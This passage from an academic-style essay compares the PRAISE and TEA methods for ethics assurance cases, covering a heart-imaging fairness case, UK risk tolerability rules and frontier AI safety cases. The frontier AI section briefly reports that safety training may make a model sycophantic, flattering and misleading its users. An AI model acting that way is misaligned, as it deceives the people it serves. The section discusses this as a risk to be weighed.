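A team that adopts PRAISE takes on its four principles and most of its structure. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute leave more to the team. Their method guides how the team reasons, but the team chooses its own ethical goal and specifies it with help from the people the system will affect.

Burr and Leslie (2022) set out the approach in *Ethical assurance*, partly because safety methods left so little room for other values. They quote York's AMLAS guidance, which treats security or usability as a safety requirement only where it influences how safety-critical the component's output is. Under that rule, a safety case covers people's ability to understand a model only where it affects safety. Burr and Leslie wanted teams to be able to argue for explainability or fairness for its own sake. They also wanted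 one structure to hold the results of the many audits and assessments other researchers had proposed.

Ethical assurance grew into TEA, which Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024) describe most fully in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*. Porter and Habli, who helped to create PRAISE, co-wrote that report, and York researchers helped to build the TEA software, but PRAISE and TEA differ over how much of a moral argument to write before a project begins.

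### Why leave the goal open

Words such as "fair" and "explainable" mean little until someone specifies who will use a system and for what. The Alan Turing Institute's introductory guide to the method, *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, compares an AI system that patients use at home through a smartphone app with one that trained staff use in a hospital. A hospital doctor might need to know how the developers tested the system and how uncertain its prediction is to explain her own decision. A patient at home might mainly need a plain reason for the result and a way to contest it. Anyone who set the requirements for explainability in advance would have to guess whose needs to meet.

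People outside the team may also understand the goal better than the experts do. In mental healthcare, most people agree that outcomes such as suicide and chronic stress are bad, but they agree much less about good outcomes because recovery means different things to different people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* warns that a team that overlooks this could build an app that benefits only the users who share its idea of recovery. The team would make that mistake before collecting any data, and a later test of the app's accuracy might not reveal it.

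Any fixed list of principles can also have gaps. When the Turing researchers asked regulators, developers and other researchers which values mattered in digital mental healthcare, they found that their own list had no clear place for patient choice and self-determination. The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy Digital Mental Healthcare* reports that two workshop groups then considered the same imaginary decision-support tool for psychiatrists. One group chose to argue about fair outcomes for patients, and the other about the tool's long-term effect on psychiatrists' judgement. A team that had to fill in a fairness template might never have raised the second concern.

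These points count more against a rigid template than against PRAISE, since Porter and colleagues also want teams to consult people and to revise the structure when objections require it. But the points do support the modest conclusion that a team should be able to change the goal as well as the claims and evidence beneath it.

### From reflection to a published case

Burr and colleagues divide the work into reflection, action and justification. The team first considers what could go wrong and which ethical goal it should argue for. Its actions during the project then allow it to make *property claims*, specific claims about the project or the system, and produce evidence for them. Finally, the team assembles the claims and evidence into a case that justifies the goal.

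To organise the team's reflection, the Turing Institute approach divides a project into twelve stages, four each for design, development and deployment. In one example, a hospital wants to predict seasonal influenza outbreaks so that it has enough staff, beds and supplies. At the data stage, the team notices that people who post about flu on social media may differ in age from those most affected by it, and that past records leave out many people from communities that rarely seek care. At the testing stage, it plans to check the model on different periods and, if possible, on a different population. At the user training stage, it worries that staff may rely on the predictions too much or too little. Each concern suggests an action and, later, a claim. For example, if the team collected extra data, it could claim that the training data adequately represent communities that rarely seek care,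 and offer an analysis of the data as evidence.

Going through the stages can also show a project team that it needs to justify its technical defaults. Burr and colleagues discuss software from York that predicts whether patients with Type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. When a patient's record lacked a value such as body mass index, the developers filled in the average from other patients. They chose types of model that were common in diabetes research and used the accuracy measures that came with their software package. Burr and colleagues think a fairness case should give reasons for these choices, even though none of them is obviously unfair. If one group had more gaps in their records, the averages could easily misdescribe that group.

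Some of the reasons would have to be moral. If clinicians must watch for errors once the diabetes software is in use, the team should explain why it is fair to give them that job. Perhaps the hospital pays them for it or relieves them of other duties. Many assurance cases would put "clinicians will monitor the system" in a context element, as a plain description. Here the team has to defend the arrangement, which turns a normative premise into an explicit claim, much as G4 did in the triage example.

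The last step is to publish the case so that other people can challenge it. Burr and colleagues accept that an assurance case usually presents only one side, and that a company could select evidence to make a project look more ethical than it is. They reply that critics are more likely to expose a weak argument if the case is open to them. Publication has limits, since a case may contain sensitive information or trade secrets, or help people game the system. It also achieves little unless someone with enough time and knowledge reads the case.

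The Turing Institute researchers appeal to Scanlon when explaining why publication matters, as Porter and colleagues do, but they use his work differently. In PRAISE, what people could reasonably reject defines the top-level goal. In TEA, giving reasons that others could accept is an ideal for public argument, along with impartiality and mutual respect. A team could meet that ideal by arguing carefully and openly about explainability, without claiming that the people affected could not reasonably reject the system.

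### SAFE-D and its core attributes

TEA comes with five suggested goals, known as SAFE-D: sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Teams may use their own principles instead. Sustainability here includes safety and whether a system's benefits last. Workshop participants named values, which the Alan Turing Institute then sorted under the five goals.

| Goal | Some of the values sorted under it |
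|---|---|
| Sustainability | Safety, usefulness, fitness for purpose, monitoring |
| Accountability | Expert leadership, regulation, honesty, redress |
| Fairness | Equal access, diversity, absence of bias, joint design |
| Explainability | Clarity, transparency, accessible information |
| Data stewardship | Privacy, confidentiality, control over one's own data |

Each goal has several narrower aspects, called *core attributes*. A team uses an attribute as a strategy, such as "argument over non-discrimination", to guide its search for claims. The team then works out for itself what it would have to claim to make that argument.

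The content of these goals can come from people outside the project. Under the core attribute of transparency and accountability, the Alan Turing Institute's explainability pattern for mental health technology recommends stating who funded the project and whether anyone had a conflict of interest. People who had used these technologies had said that this information affected whether they trusted the technologies. An engineer working alone on explainability would probably have focused on the model and overlooked its funding.

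### What TEA keeps from GSN

TEA uses a simplified version of GSN. Burr and colleagues gave up some of what GSN can express so that people without technical training could follow the arguments. The table compares the elements in the Alan Turing Institute's introductory guide with their nearest GSN equivalents.

| TEA element | GSN element | Use in TEA |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | Top-level goal | States the ethical goal |
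| Property claim | Lower goal | Makes a specific claim about the project or system |
| Strategy | Strategy | Groups property claims into sub-arguments |
| Evidence | Solution | Supports a property claim |
| Context | Context | Limits the scope of an element |
| None | Assumption | |
| None | Justification | |

The TEA Platform's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (2024), a draft from April of that year, has the same five elements as the introductory guide but allows context only beside the goal claim. The guide also allows it beside property claims and strategies. Current documentation does not fully resolve this difference. The TEA Platform's *Element Types Guide* lists four core types and leaves out context, but the platform's glossary still counts context among the parts of an argument. Earlier ICO guidance, which Turing researchers helped to design, went further and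 let authors attach "justification components" explaining why they had chosen their claims.

TEA drops the justification element, so an author has no oval for a premise like J1 in the triage example, that shorter waits justify the remaining risk. She can turn the premise into a property claim, which then needs support, as promotion is meant to ensure. She can also leave it out, which is worse than keeping the oval, because a sceptical doctor could at least read J1 and object to it.

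TEA's advice about property claims may lead teams to leave such premises out. The TEA Platform's draft standard describes a property claim as a "measurable requirement", and its current *Element Types Guide* calls property claims "specific, testable". "The tool ranks fewer than 1 in 200 urgent patients as non-urgent" fits these descriptions, but "The division of benefit and risk between these groups is fair" does not. A team that followed the advice literally would have a moral claim at the top and factual claims below, with nothing to explain why those facts amount to fairness.

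Under the draft standard, that explanation does not belong in a strategy, because strategies should contain nothing that affects the validity of the argument. This rule resembles SCSC's warning about load-bearing strategies, and it is sensible as long as the explanation becomes a claim instead.

The draft standard also advises against nesting property claims more than three levels deep. It gives no reason, but one of TEA's aims is to make arguments easy for newcomers to read, and shallow arguments are easier. In the triage case, G4 ("the benefit justifies the risk") would be the first level, G7 ("the division is fair") the second, and a claim defending the idea of fairness behind G7 the third. Three levels are probably enough for most purposes, but if somebody disputed the idea of fairness itself, the team would have to answer outside the diagram or ignore the advice.

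### A fairness case for a heart-imaging tool

In 2022 the Turing researchers developed a fairness pattern for digital mental health with the help of stakeholders. The Alan Turing Institute calls it a starting point for discussion and warns against using it as a checklist. Besides the usual descriptions of the system and its context, it has a placeholder for the stakeholders, who include people other than direct users. Four core attributes divide the argument:

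- **Bias mitigation.** There are too many kinds of bias to list, so the team describes how it looked for them and lets stakeholders judge whether it dealt with enough of them.
- **Non-exclusion.** The team considers whether its design shuts out people with particular accessibility needs, or leaves some patients of a public health service with a worse alternative.
- **Non-discrimination.** The team looks at groups whom the law protects, and at disadvantages linked to housing or employment. It also explains its choice of statistical fairness measure, which matters because common measures can conflict.
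- **Equitable impact.** The team considers people's autonomy, gives extra weight to those who are worst off, and checks whether benefits fade or harms grow over time.

Giving extra weight to the worst off is a moral position called prioritarianism, which many people reject. The pattern therefore includes a disputed moral position, even though the method is neutral.

Burr and colleagues use a revised set of attributes, with "diversity and inclusivity" replacing non-exclusion, in an assurance case for software that measures scar tissue in the heart. The Scar Quantification Tool isolates the left atrium, the heart's upper left chamber, on a magnetic resonance scan and produces a three-dimensional map of its scars, which play a part in abnormal heart rhythms. The context element describes trained professionals using the tool to support diagnosis and decisions, although it was only a research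 tool at the time.

The table below gives the whole argument, slightly shortened. The third column shows whether each claim concerns facts, how the team worked or what is morally acceptable.

| Element | Claim | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal claim G1 | The design and development of the tool ensure fair and equitable use and impact. | Moral, with procedural wording | Property claims P1 to P6 |
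| P1, under bias mitigation | The tool reduces undesirable variation between operators, which limits the effect of their cognitive biases. | Factual | Reproducibility study |
| P2, under diversity and inclusivity | Clear images help patients to take part in decisions. | Factual | None yet |
| P3, under diversity and inclusivity | The interface is intuitive and follows best practice. | Factual and procedural | Operating protocol written with clinicians |
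| P4, under equitable impact | The tool is open-source and clinicians can easily obtain it. | Factual | Public code repository and licence |
| P5, under equitable impact | The tool needs little computing power, so it can be widely used. | Factual | None yet |
| P6, under non-discrimination | The tool does not discriminate between patient groups, and its results are consistent for users with different training. | Factual and moral | Women make up 42 per cent of the input data, but most accuracy checks across groups are still to come |

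Burr and colleagues call the case incomplete and, to their credit, show the gaps in the last column. P1 has some of the best support. In the reproducibility study, the tool's results were consistent between operators and when the same operator used it on different occasions, and they were more reproducible than those of visual assessment. This is good evidence of consistency, but a tool can be consistently wrong about one group of patients. Burr and colleagues similarly say that standardisation is valuable only if the diagnosis also becomes more accurate.

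P6, which concerns errors that fall on particular groups, has much weaker support. The team lacks diverse data for testing the tool. It also keeps adjusting the model as new scans arrive, so a good test result could soon be out of date. Even with plenty of data, the team would have to decide how large a difference in accuracy between groups counts as discrimination, and the case doesn't set or justify a limit.

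The evidence for P4 is nearly perfect, since anyone can visit the repository and read the licence, but its relevance to fairness is harder to establish. Burr and colleagues concede that the connection between open-source software and fairness may not be immediately clear, and explain that healthcare providers do not all have equal access to software. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on the normative premise that a fair tool should be affordable for providers with less money. That premise appears only in their commentary, not in the diagram.

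The argument also omits a larger premise, that the four attributes together are enough for fairness. The strategies name the attributes but give no reason for choosing them. Someone who thought fairness required priority for the sickest patients could accept all six property claims and still deny G1, and the premise she rejected would not appear in the diagram. P2 and P3 also don't match their strategy, which concerns diversity and inclusivity in how the project is run, because neither claim is about who ran it.

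TEA can include the missing premises. The team could add a property claim that the four attributes cover what patients and clinicians mean by fairness, and support it with a record of what those groups said, but nothing in the method prompts the team to do this.

### What a neutral method gains and loses

A hospital that has its own ethical principles can use TEA without first agreeing to another set. A small research group can also publish a claim it can defend. The developers of the heart tool could report how reproducible its results are without measuring benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy for every group, as PRAISE would require.

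The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a case study for the UK government, lists "making the implicit explicit" among TEA's benefits. The phrase refers to the practical steps and decisions a team takes during a project. TEA seems well suited to recording these, as the diabetes example shows. Whether the moral reasons behind the decisions also become explicit depends much more on the team.

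The same freedom lets a team choose the goal it can most easily meet. The operator of the robo-taxis could publish an excellent explainability case without mentioning the human taxi drivers who would lose their work. It might not be acting in bad faith, since the drivers are not relevant to whether passengers understand the software. PRAISE at least requires a justice argument covering all the affected groups, although a team can still overlook one.

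Building a separate case for every SAFE-D goal would not fully solve this problem. The dispute over extra cameras on the taxis would be split between a sustainability case, which includes safety, and a data stewardship case, which includes privacy. A team could argue both cases honestly without addressing whether the gain in safety was worth the loss of privacy. Somebody still has to decide whether to put the taxis on the road, but TEA may never require that person to write down how she weighed the cases against each other. TEA therefore seems better suited to a team that wants to build something fairly than to a city council deciding whether to allow it.

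Arguments that teams build in different ways are also hard to compare. A developer at one of the workshops complained that the open-ended method left it unclear what to include and could make cases from different manufacturers difficult to compare. The Alan Turing Institute replied that argument patterns and further guidance could help. They probably could, but the more closely teams follow a common pattern, the less they work out for themselves, and the goal was originally left open so that they would do that work.

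### Patterns and modules on the current platform

TEA has been moving towards shared patterns. The TEA Platform's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes an online tool for building cases, training modules and a section where users can browse public cases and patterns. Users can comment on individual elements and control who may see or edit a case. Community plugins are still only planned. The Turing Institute pays for maintenance, and since October 2024 a research programme on digital twins of the heart has also supported the work. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical thing, such as one patient's heart.

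The Turing team has also worked with about 45 researchers and developers to draft three patterns for digital twins, according to a project note also titled *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. One is for explainable twins in healthcare, one for accurate twins of natural environments, and one for twins of infrastructure that are both safe and fair. Anyone who uses the infrastructure pattern will have to consider both values in one argument.

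Joining whole cases would go further, but in 2024 Burr and colleagues described modular cases as a priority that the platform did not yet support. The current *Element Types Guide* mentions a "module extension" that allows more than one goal claim. With modules, a team could place its cases for safety, fairness and privacy under a single claim that the use of the system is acceptable, much as PRAISE does. It would then have to argue that the extra cameras were worth the loss of privacy. A team could still avoid that argument by keeping its cases separate.

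## The case for keeping moral thresholds out of the argument

Under both PRAISE and TEA, a project team argues for moral claims. Some critics think the team should not make these arguments. They think a public authority should decide how much risk is acceptable, and the assurance case should show only that the system stays within that limit. Other critics object to the claims themselves, because they think principles such as justice and autonomy are too vague for anyone to base an argument on.

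### Leaving the threshold to an authority

In the triage example, the hospital's claims about the tool and the nurses together imply that fewer than 1 in 2,000 urgent patients wait too long because of a wrong ranking. If a national health regulator had already ruled that triage software may delay care for at most 1 in 2,000 urgent patients, the hospital could cite that rule in a context element. It could then delete J1, its unsupported statement about shorter waits, and would have only factual claims left to argue.

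Having a regulator set the limit has several advantages. The hospital wants to use the tool and may already have paid for it, so it is badly placed to judge how many delayed patients are too many. A regulator's limit would also give patients at different hospitals the same protection. Anyone who thought the limit too lax could take the complaint to a public body, which is better suited to handle it than a hospital's software team. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) calls regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds".

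British safety regulation divides the work in roughly this way. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes a framework with three regions, which the regulator first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended to other hazards. If an activity's risks are *unacceptable*, HSE will rule it out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. If they are *broadly acceptable*, HSE will not usually ask for more precautions. Between the two are *tolerable* risks, which people put up with for a benefit such as employment or electricity, on the understanding that somebody has assessed the risks properly and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

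HSE gives figures for some of the boundaries, although it wants people to apply them with common sense and not as rigid benchmarks.

| Risk | Boundary | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Tolerable / unacceptable | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" | Tolerable / unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable / tolerable | 1 in 1 million a year |
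| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | Tolerable / unacceptable | 1 in 5,000 a year |

The limit for major accidents has an unusually clear origin in the case of a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE built its criteria on that decision. A chemical company that cites the limit is therefore relying on a moral judgement that ministers made in public, and doesn't have to defend that judgement itself.

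An operator that stays within the limit must also make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The legal test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. In most harder cases, inspectors compare the employer's precautions with established good practice, which HSE works out in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. If a new technology has no established good practice, the employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice instead.

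So even in the UK system, much of the moral judgement stays inside the safety case. The regulator decides where the unacceptable region begins, but the operator has to argue that one more precaution would cost too much for the safety it would bring. HSE admits that no simple formula can settle this. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

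### What an official limit leaves open

HSE has proposed numerical limits for very few kinds of risk, mainly the risk of death. These limits would do little to help a team decide how much surveillance pedestrians should accept from a robo-taxi.

Even for death, the limits seldom affect decisions. In 1999–2000 the death rate among construction workers was about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, below the level HSE treats as broadly acceptable. HSE took enforcement action over gas anyway, because some landlords were saving money by skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk. The average risk was tiny but it fell unfairly on one group, and a team using PRAISE's justice argument is meant to look for that kind of unfairness.

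A defender of external limits could reply that fairness is the regulator's job. HSE says it considers much broader issues when regulating a risk than it expects an individual company to consider. This is a good reply where the regulator does consider fairness, as HSE did with gas. It is less convincing for taxi drivers who would lose their income to robo-taxis, since a safety regulator would have little reason to consider them.

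The limit also has to suit the system. HSE warns that its criteria for major industrial sites may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A robo-taxi company that borrowed those criteria would be implying that they suit taxis. At least that claim should be a goal in the argument, even if an authority chose the limit.

Finally, "tolerable" is a weaker standard than PRAISE's "ethically acceptable". HSE calls a risk tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it, and says explicitly that not everyone would agree to have the risk imposed on them. A taxi service could pass this test while some residents still had reasonable grounds to reject it. Showing that the risks are tolerable is useful, but the operator would need a further argument to reach HG1.

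### Frontier AI safety cases

Early proposals for frontier AI borrowed the same division of work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described a safety case as having a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objectives define "safe enough", and the arguments show that the system meets them. In the paper's sample case, a risk is unacceptable if the system's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. Buhl, Sett and colleagues noted that regulators typically set the objectives where there is regulation. They wanted reviewers to assess the choice of objectives when a developer sets its own.

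Buhl and colleagues left some thresholds open to argument. They expected early safety cases to rely on limits to what a model can do, because nobody could estimate the risk directly with much confidence. A developer might argue that its model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues insisted that the developer also explain why a model below those limits is safe enough, since a company can follow its own policy even if the policy is inadequate. But they allowed early cases to use a broad objective such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk", which, like "acceptably safe", does not settle the moral question of how much risk is acceptable.

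Feakins and colleagues have since criticised this line of work for taking the name of the safety case without enough of the risk management that normally goes with it. Much of their complaint is that developers should build the argument throughout a system's life, not only when they are about to release it. They also ask who decides what counts as a hazard. One influential proposal for frontier AI covers only catastrophes, which it describes in terms of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the likely damage reaches that level.

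They answer that the people with a stake in the system, including regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept a particular risk or spend more on reducing it. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on human feedback so that it will refuse to help with chemical or biological weapons. The training may also make the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with people, and the risk owner may choose to accept this. But the risk owner would be the company, and the people misled by the flattery would be its users, so a safety case that recorded only the company's acceptance would leave out those with the best reason to object.

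Feakins and colleagues also suggest that ALARP can help when human extinction is counted as infinitely bad. Even a negligible chance of extinction is then an infinite risk, and nobody could ever release a model that carried it. Under ALARP, the risk owner could go ahead once further precautions became grossly disproportionate. This does not seem to work, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite risk. Somebody would first have to give extinction a finite weight or decide that some probabilities are small enough to ignore. HSE's framework deals with extreme cases through its unacceptable region, and HSE says that some consequences are too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. ALARP cannot determine whether a frontier model belongs in that region, because that depends on the upper limit.

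### When developers choose their own limits

All of this is easier if an authority has set an upper limit. According to Feakins and colleagues, frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts because it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains part of the difficulty in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators could work from accident data and well-understood failures, whereas frontier AI has little history and may fail in new ways. The Forum also accepts that setting thresholds will involve difficult discussions about "normative tradeoffs".

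Proposed thresholds differ enormously. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policy with government guidance, found that the literature supported maximum frequencies from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year for events that kill at least 1,000 people, a millionfold range. IAPS thought that the thresholds in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy were probably above even this range, and wanted a government or industry body to take over setting them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, suggests that a demanding safety case might have to keep the total existential risk from a company below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. Spread evenly over 25 years, that would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is a thousand times the sample figure in Buhl and colleagues, for a far worse event.

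A developer that picks one of these numbers and puts it in a context element has made an important moral choice without arguing for it. The case for keeping thresholds out of the argument depends on a legitimate authority having set them, so it does not apply here. The developer should turn its threshold into a goal, such as "the people at risk have good reason to accept this limit", and try to support it, perhaps by comparing the limit with those in other industries or reporting what people outside the company said about it. It should also choose the number before it sees the test results, so that it can't pick a threshold its model already meets. This would not make the developer a legitimate authority, but it would give reviewers an argument to assess.

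### Are the principles too thin?

A new goal about fairness or autonomy would not much reassure critics of AI ethics principles. Luke Munn, whose criticisms Porter and colleagues summarise, calls such principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He thinks they are meaningless because organisations publish abstract, contested words without explaining what they mean or what to do when they conflict. In his view, they are also isolated because engineers seldom meet them in training or daily work, and toothless because nobody enforces them. A robo-taxi company could announce its commitment to justice, change nothing about its service and suffer no consequences.

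*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, makes a related argument that matters for PRAISE, which borrows its four principles from medicine. Mittelstadt argues that medicine can use principles because of the institutions around them. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, belong to an old profession with its own norms of good conduct, and have proven methods for turning principles into practice. They can also be sued or lose their licences if they behave badly. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may differ from those of users. They come from many disciplines, have few tested methods for applying principles and rarely face professional sanctions. If Mittelstadt is right, a hospital ethics committee's good use of "beneficence" is little evidence that a software team could use it well.

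The contrast is probably strongest for consumer software. Teams that build triage tools work with doctors and nurses who have professional duties, and teams that build aircraft systems have to satisfy a regulator, so these teams already have some of what Mittelstadt finds missing.

Others deny that the four principles work well even in medicine. In *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that principles such as beneficence are more like chapter headings than rules. In their view, each one names some considerations for a doctor but gives her no guidance on how to act on them, and no underlying theory ranks the principles when they conflict. Porter and colleagues, for example, place both safety and privacy under non-maleficence, so even a strict ranking of the four principles would not settle whether to install the extra cameras on the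 robo-taxis.

*Casuists* object to starting from principles, as a GSN argument built around them does. They think hard moral cases are unique, and that people should judge them by comparison with paradigm cases, about which nearly everyone agrees. Porter and colleagues quote the worry that relying on the four principles will override people's "proper feeling for the deeper demands of ethics". Stephen Toulmin, the philosopher who inspired GSN, was one of the best-known modern defenders of casuistry.

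### How well York's replies work

Porter and colleagues respond to the charge that principles are meaningless by saying that they define their terms and that the justice argument gives the team a place to reason about trade-offs. The definitions do help, because "justice" could mean almost anything in a company's declaration, whereas in PRAISE it concerns what each affected group gains and loses. A critic can therefore point to the taxi drivers and ask what they get. People will still disagree about what is equitable, but the disagreement will be about a particular group and a particular loss.

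Clouser and Gert's objection is harder to answer, because the pattern gives the team a place to discuss trade-offs but no way to decide them. Porter and colleagues give justice priority over the other principles, but this priority concerns the structure of the argument. It does not establish how much privacy a given gain in safety is worth.

Porter and colleagues respond to the charge of isolation by saying that their pattern can include the detailed technical work that Munn prefers to statements of principle. For example, a team can use AMLAS to guide an investigation of a dataset's origin and quality as part of the non-maleficence argument. Using a notation that safety engineers already know should also help. However, the example comes from safety engineering, and Munn's charge applies more strongly to beneficence and autonomy because they lack comparable methods.

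The reply to the "toothless" objection is the weakest. Porter and colleagues expect ethical frameworks to inform regulation and eventually the approval of systems, which would make the frameworks harder for companies to ignore. That may happen, but it depends on regulators, and nothing in the pattern makes it more likely. The law forced North Sea operators to write safety cases, but a taxi company faces no such pressure to write a PRAISE case. Mittelstadt's point about accountability goes unanswered for the same reason. The kind of authority that defenders of external thresholds want could address both objections if it could demand a moral argument and reject a bad one, as well as set limits on risk.

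Porter and colleagues have a stronger reply to the casuists, which is that people can combine reasoning from cases with the four principles, and that applying principles takes judgement anyway. The triage example supports them. To defend G7, the claim that the division of benefit and risk is fair, the hospital could compare the tool with a telephone advice line that patients already accept, and then argue about the differences. It would then be using casuistry inside an argument built on principles. A casuist might still complain that the template fixes in advance which features of the case the team looks at. That worry is reasonable, although the team may revise the template.

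Their most general reply is that they never claimed much. They say that the principles are not sufficient to ensure good outcomes and may not be necessary, since other approaches could work, and they call the principles only a "credible" and "promising" contribution. This is honest, and it answers any critic who thinks they were offering a guarantee. But it gives a team little reason to choose PRAISE over TEA or a case-based method.

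It also fits a little awkwardly with the pattern itself, whose stated strategy for supporting HG1 is to show that the team has put the principles into practice. The most sensible reading is that the principles are not enough on their own, but specific claims drawn from them could be if the team had good support for each one. It is not obvious what would count as good support for a claim such as G7.

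## Whether a moral claim can be supported once it is made explicit

In the triage example, G7 is the claim that the tool divides benefit and risk fairly between groups of patients. The hospital might try to support it with two further goals:

- **G8:** "No group of patients waits longer, or gets more wrong rankings, than when nurses did all the ranking."
- **G9:** "A division of benefit and risk is fair if no group fares worse than before."

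G8 is factual, and the hospital can check it against its records. But G8 supports G7 only if G9 is true, and people could reject G9. If nurses had always been slow to recognise unusual heart attacks in older patients, a tool that did no worse would continue an old unfairness. The hospital could reply that nobody can fairly complain about a change that leaves them no worse off. That is another normative premise, so a reviewer can ask the hospital to justify it too.

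A chain of reasons like this has to go on forever, come back to where it started, or stop at a premise without further support. Factual claims face the same problem, but safety engineers accept a chain that ends in evidence others can check. Evidence alone cannot end a chain of moral reasons, because a study of delays, for example, cannot show whether they are fair without a premise about fairness. Every ethics assurance argument therefore rests on an unsupported moral premise, though some premises are much better places to stop than others.

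### Five words that PRAISE relies on

Porter and colleagues claim only that a PRAISE case gives defeasible reasons for its top-level goal, so they don't need to end the regress once and for all. But a team that adopts the pattern needs to know which moral standards come with support and which it has to supply itself. Most of the pattern's moral content depends on five expressions.

| Term | Where it appears | What PRAISE offers | Status |
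|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably reject" | HC1, the definition of "ethically acceptable" | An explanation, outside the diagram, of what makes an objection reasonable | Definition in a context element, with no argument for it |
| "Unjustified" harm | NG1, the main non-maleficence goal | Examples of risks that may be justifiable | Open, with some guidance |
| "Undue" constraint | AG1, the main autonomy goal, and context element AC2 | A list of the kinds of constraint to consider | Open |
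| "Tolerable" remaining risk | JG1, the main justice goal, and the residual risk matrix | A place to record the risks, but no agreed thresholds for non-physical harm | Open |
| "Equitable" distribution | JG1 and context element JC3 | A general definition and several sub-goals | Definition in a context element, plus a partial argument |

"Equitable" has the most support. Under JG3, the first of three sub-goals about distribution, the team has to remove certain combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must get compensation, and no group directly exposed to the system may have its autonomy unduly constrained. The robo-taxi service would break the first rule until human taxi drivers got something in return for their lost work, such as retraining.

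No argument supports the rules themselves. Porter and colleagues adapt them from Sven Ove Hansson's work on ethical risk analysis. The rules are plausible, but a reviewer could dispute them. For example, people who live just outside the service area might get slightly more traffic and none of the benefits. Under the first rule, the whole service would be unacceptable until somebody compensated them, which seems too strict if the extra risk is tiny.

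The term "undue" has the least support. A reader would look to AC2 for the difference between an undue constraint and a justified one. Porter and colleagues would fill AC2 with the kinds of constraint in goals AG5 to AG8, but AG5 is the claim that the system does not *unduly* nudge or coerce people, so the list uses the word it is supposed to explain. They suggest that a team that is still unsure can return to the question at JG3, where the third rule forbids undue constraints but gives no separate test for them.

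This caused a problem in the case study of Dora, software that telephones hospital patients for routine consultations. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, found that individual clinicians generally could not give or refuse consent to its use, because healthcare providers make that decision. Clinicians in the National Health Service (NHS) already follow many procedures chosen by departments or national bodies, so this constraint might not be undue for them. Kaas and colleagues left that question open. They later assumed that the constraints were not undue, and on that assumption found no clearly unacceptable combinations of roles.

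The team stated that assumption plainly and described its results as interim. Still, the team had turned a moral claim that PRAISE made a goal back into an assumption. The comparison with normal NHS practice doesn't give the claim much support either, because under JC3 the team must take account of existing injustice, and clinicians may already have had too little say.

PRAISE makes the claims about benefit, harm, autonomy and distribution explicit, but the standards for judging the evidence mostly appear in side notes or have no element in the argument.

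### A separate argument for the principles

GSN users could support such standards with a separate confidence argument, which would avoid crowding the main diagram. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, proposed putting one beside each safety argument to document why people should trust the safety argument's structure and the material it rests on. They thought engineers had been confusing the two in a single argument, and that separating them would help keep out superfluous claims and evidence.

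In the triage case, the validation study is the main argument's evidence that the tool ranks fewer than 1 in 200 urgent patients as non-urgent. A confidence argument could include the claims that the study had enough patients and that its records of who was urgent were reliable. If those claims turned out to be wrong, the error rate might still be below 1 in 200, but the hospital would no longer have good reason to believe it.

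Porter and colleagues use a confidence argument for a different kind of claim, namely that their four principles and transparency are a "plausible normative basis" for achieving ethically acceptable uses of AI. They prefer it to a justification element because it leaves room for a longer defence. The module condenses their discussion of the principles, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The many published sets of AI principles endorse much the same values.
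2. This wide endorsement is a reasonable starting point.
3. Most of the values fit under the four principles, with transparency in support.
4. Medical professionals can use the four principles, so engineers probably can too.
5. The main objections to the principles have answers.
6. The principles are therefore a plausible normative basis for ethically acceptable uses of AI.

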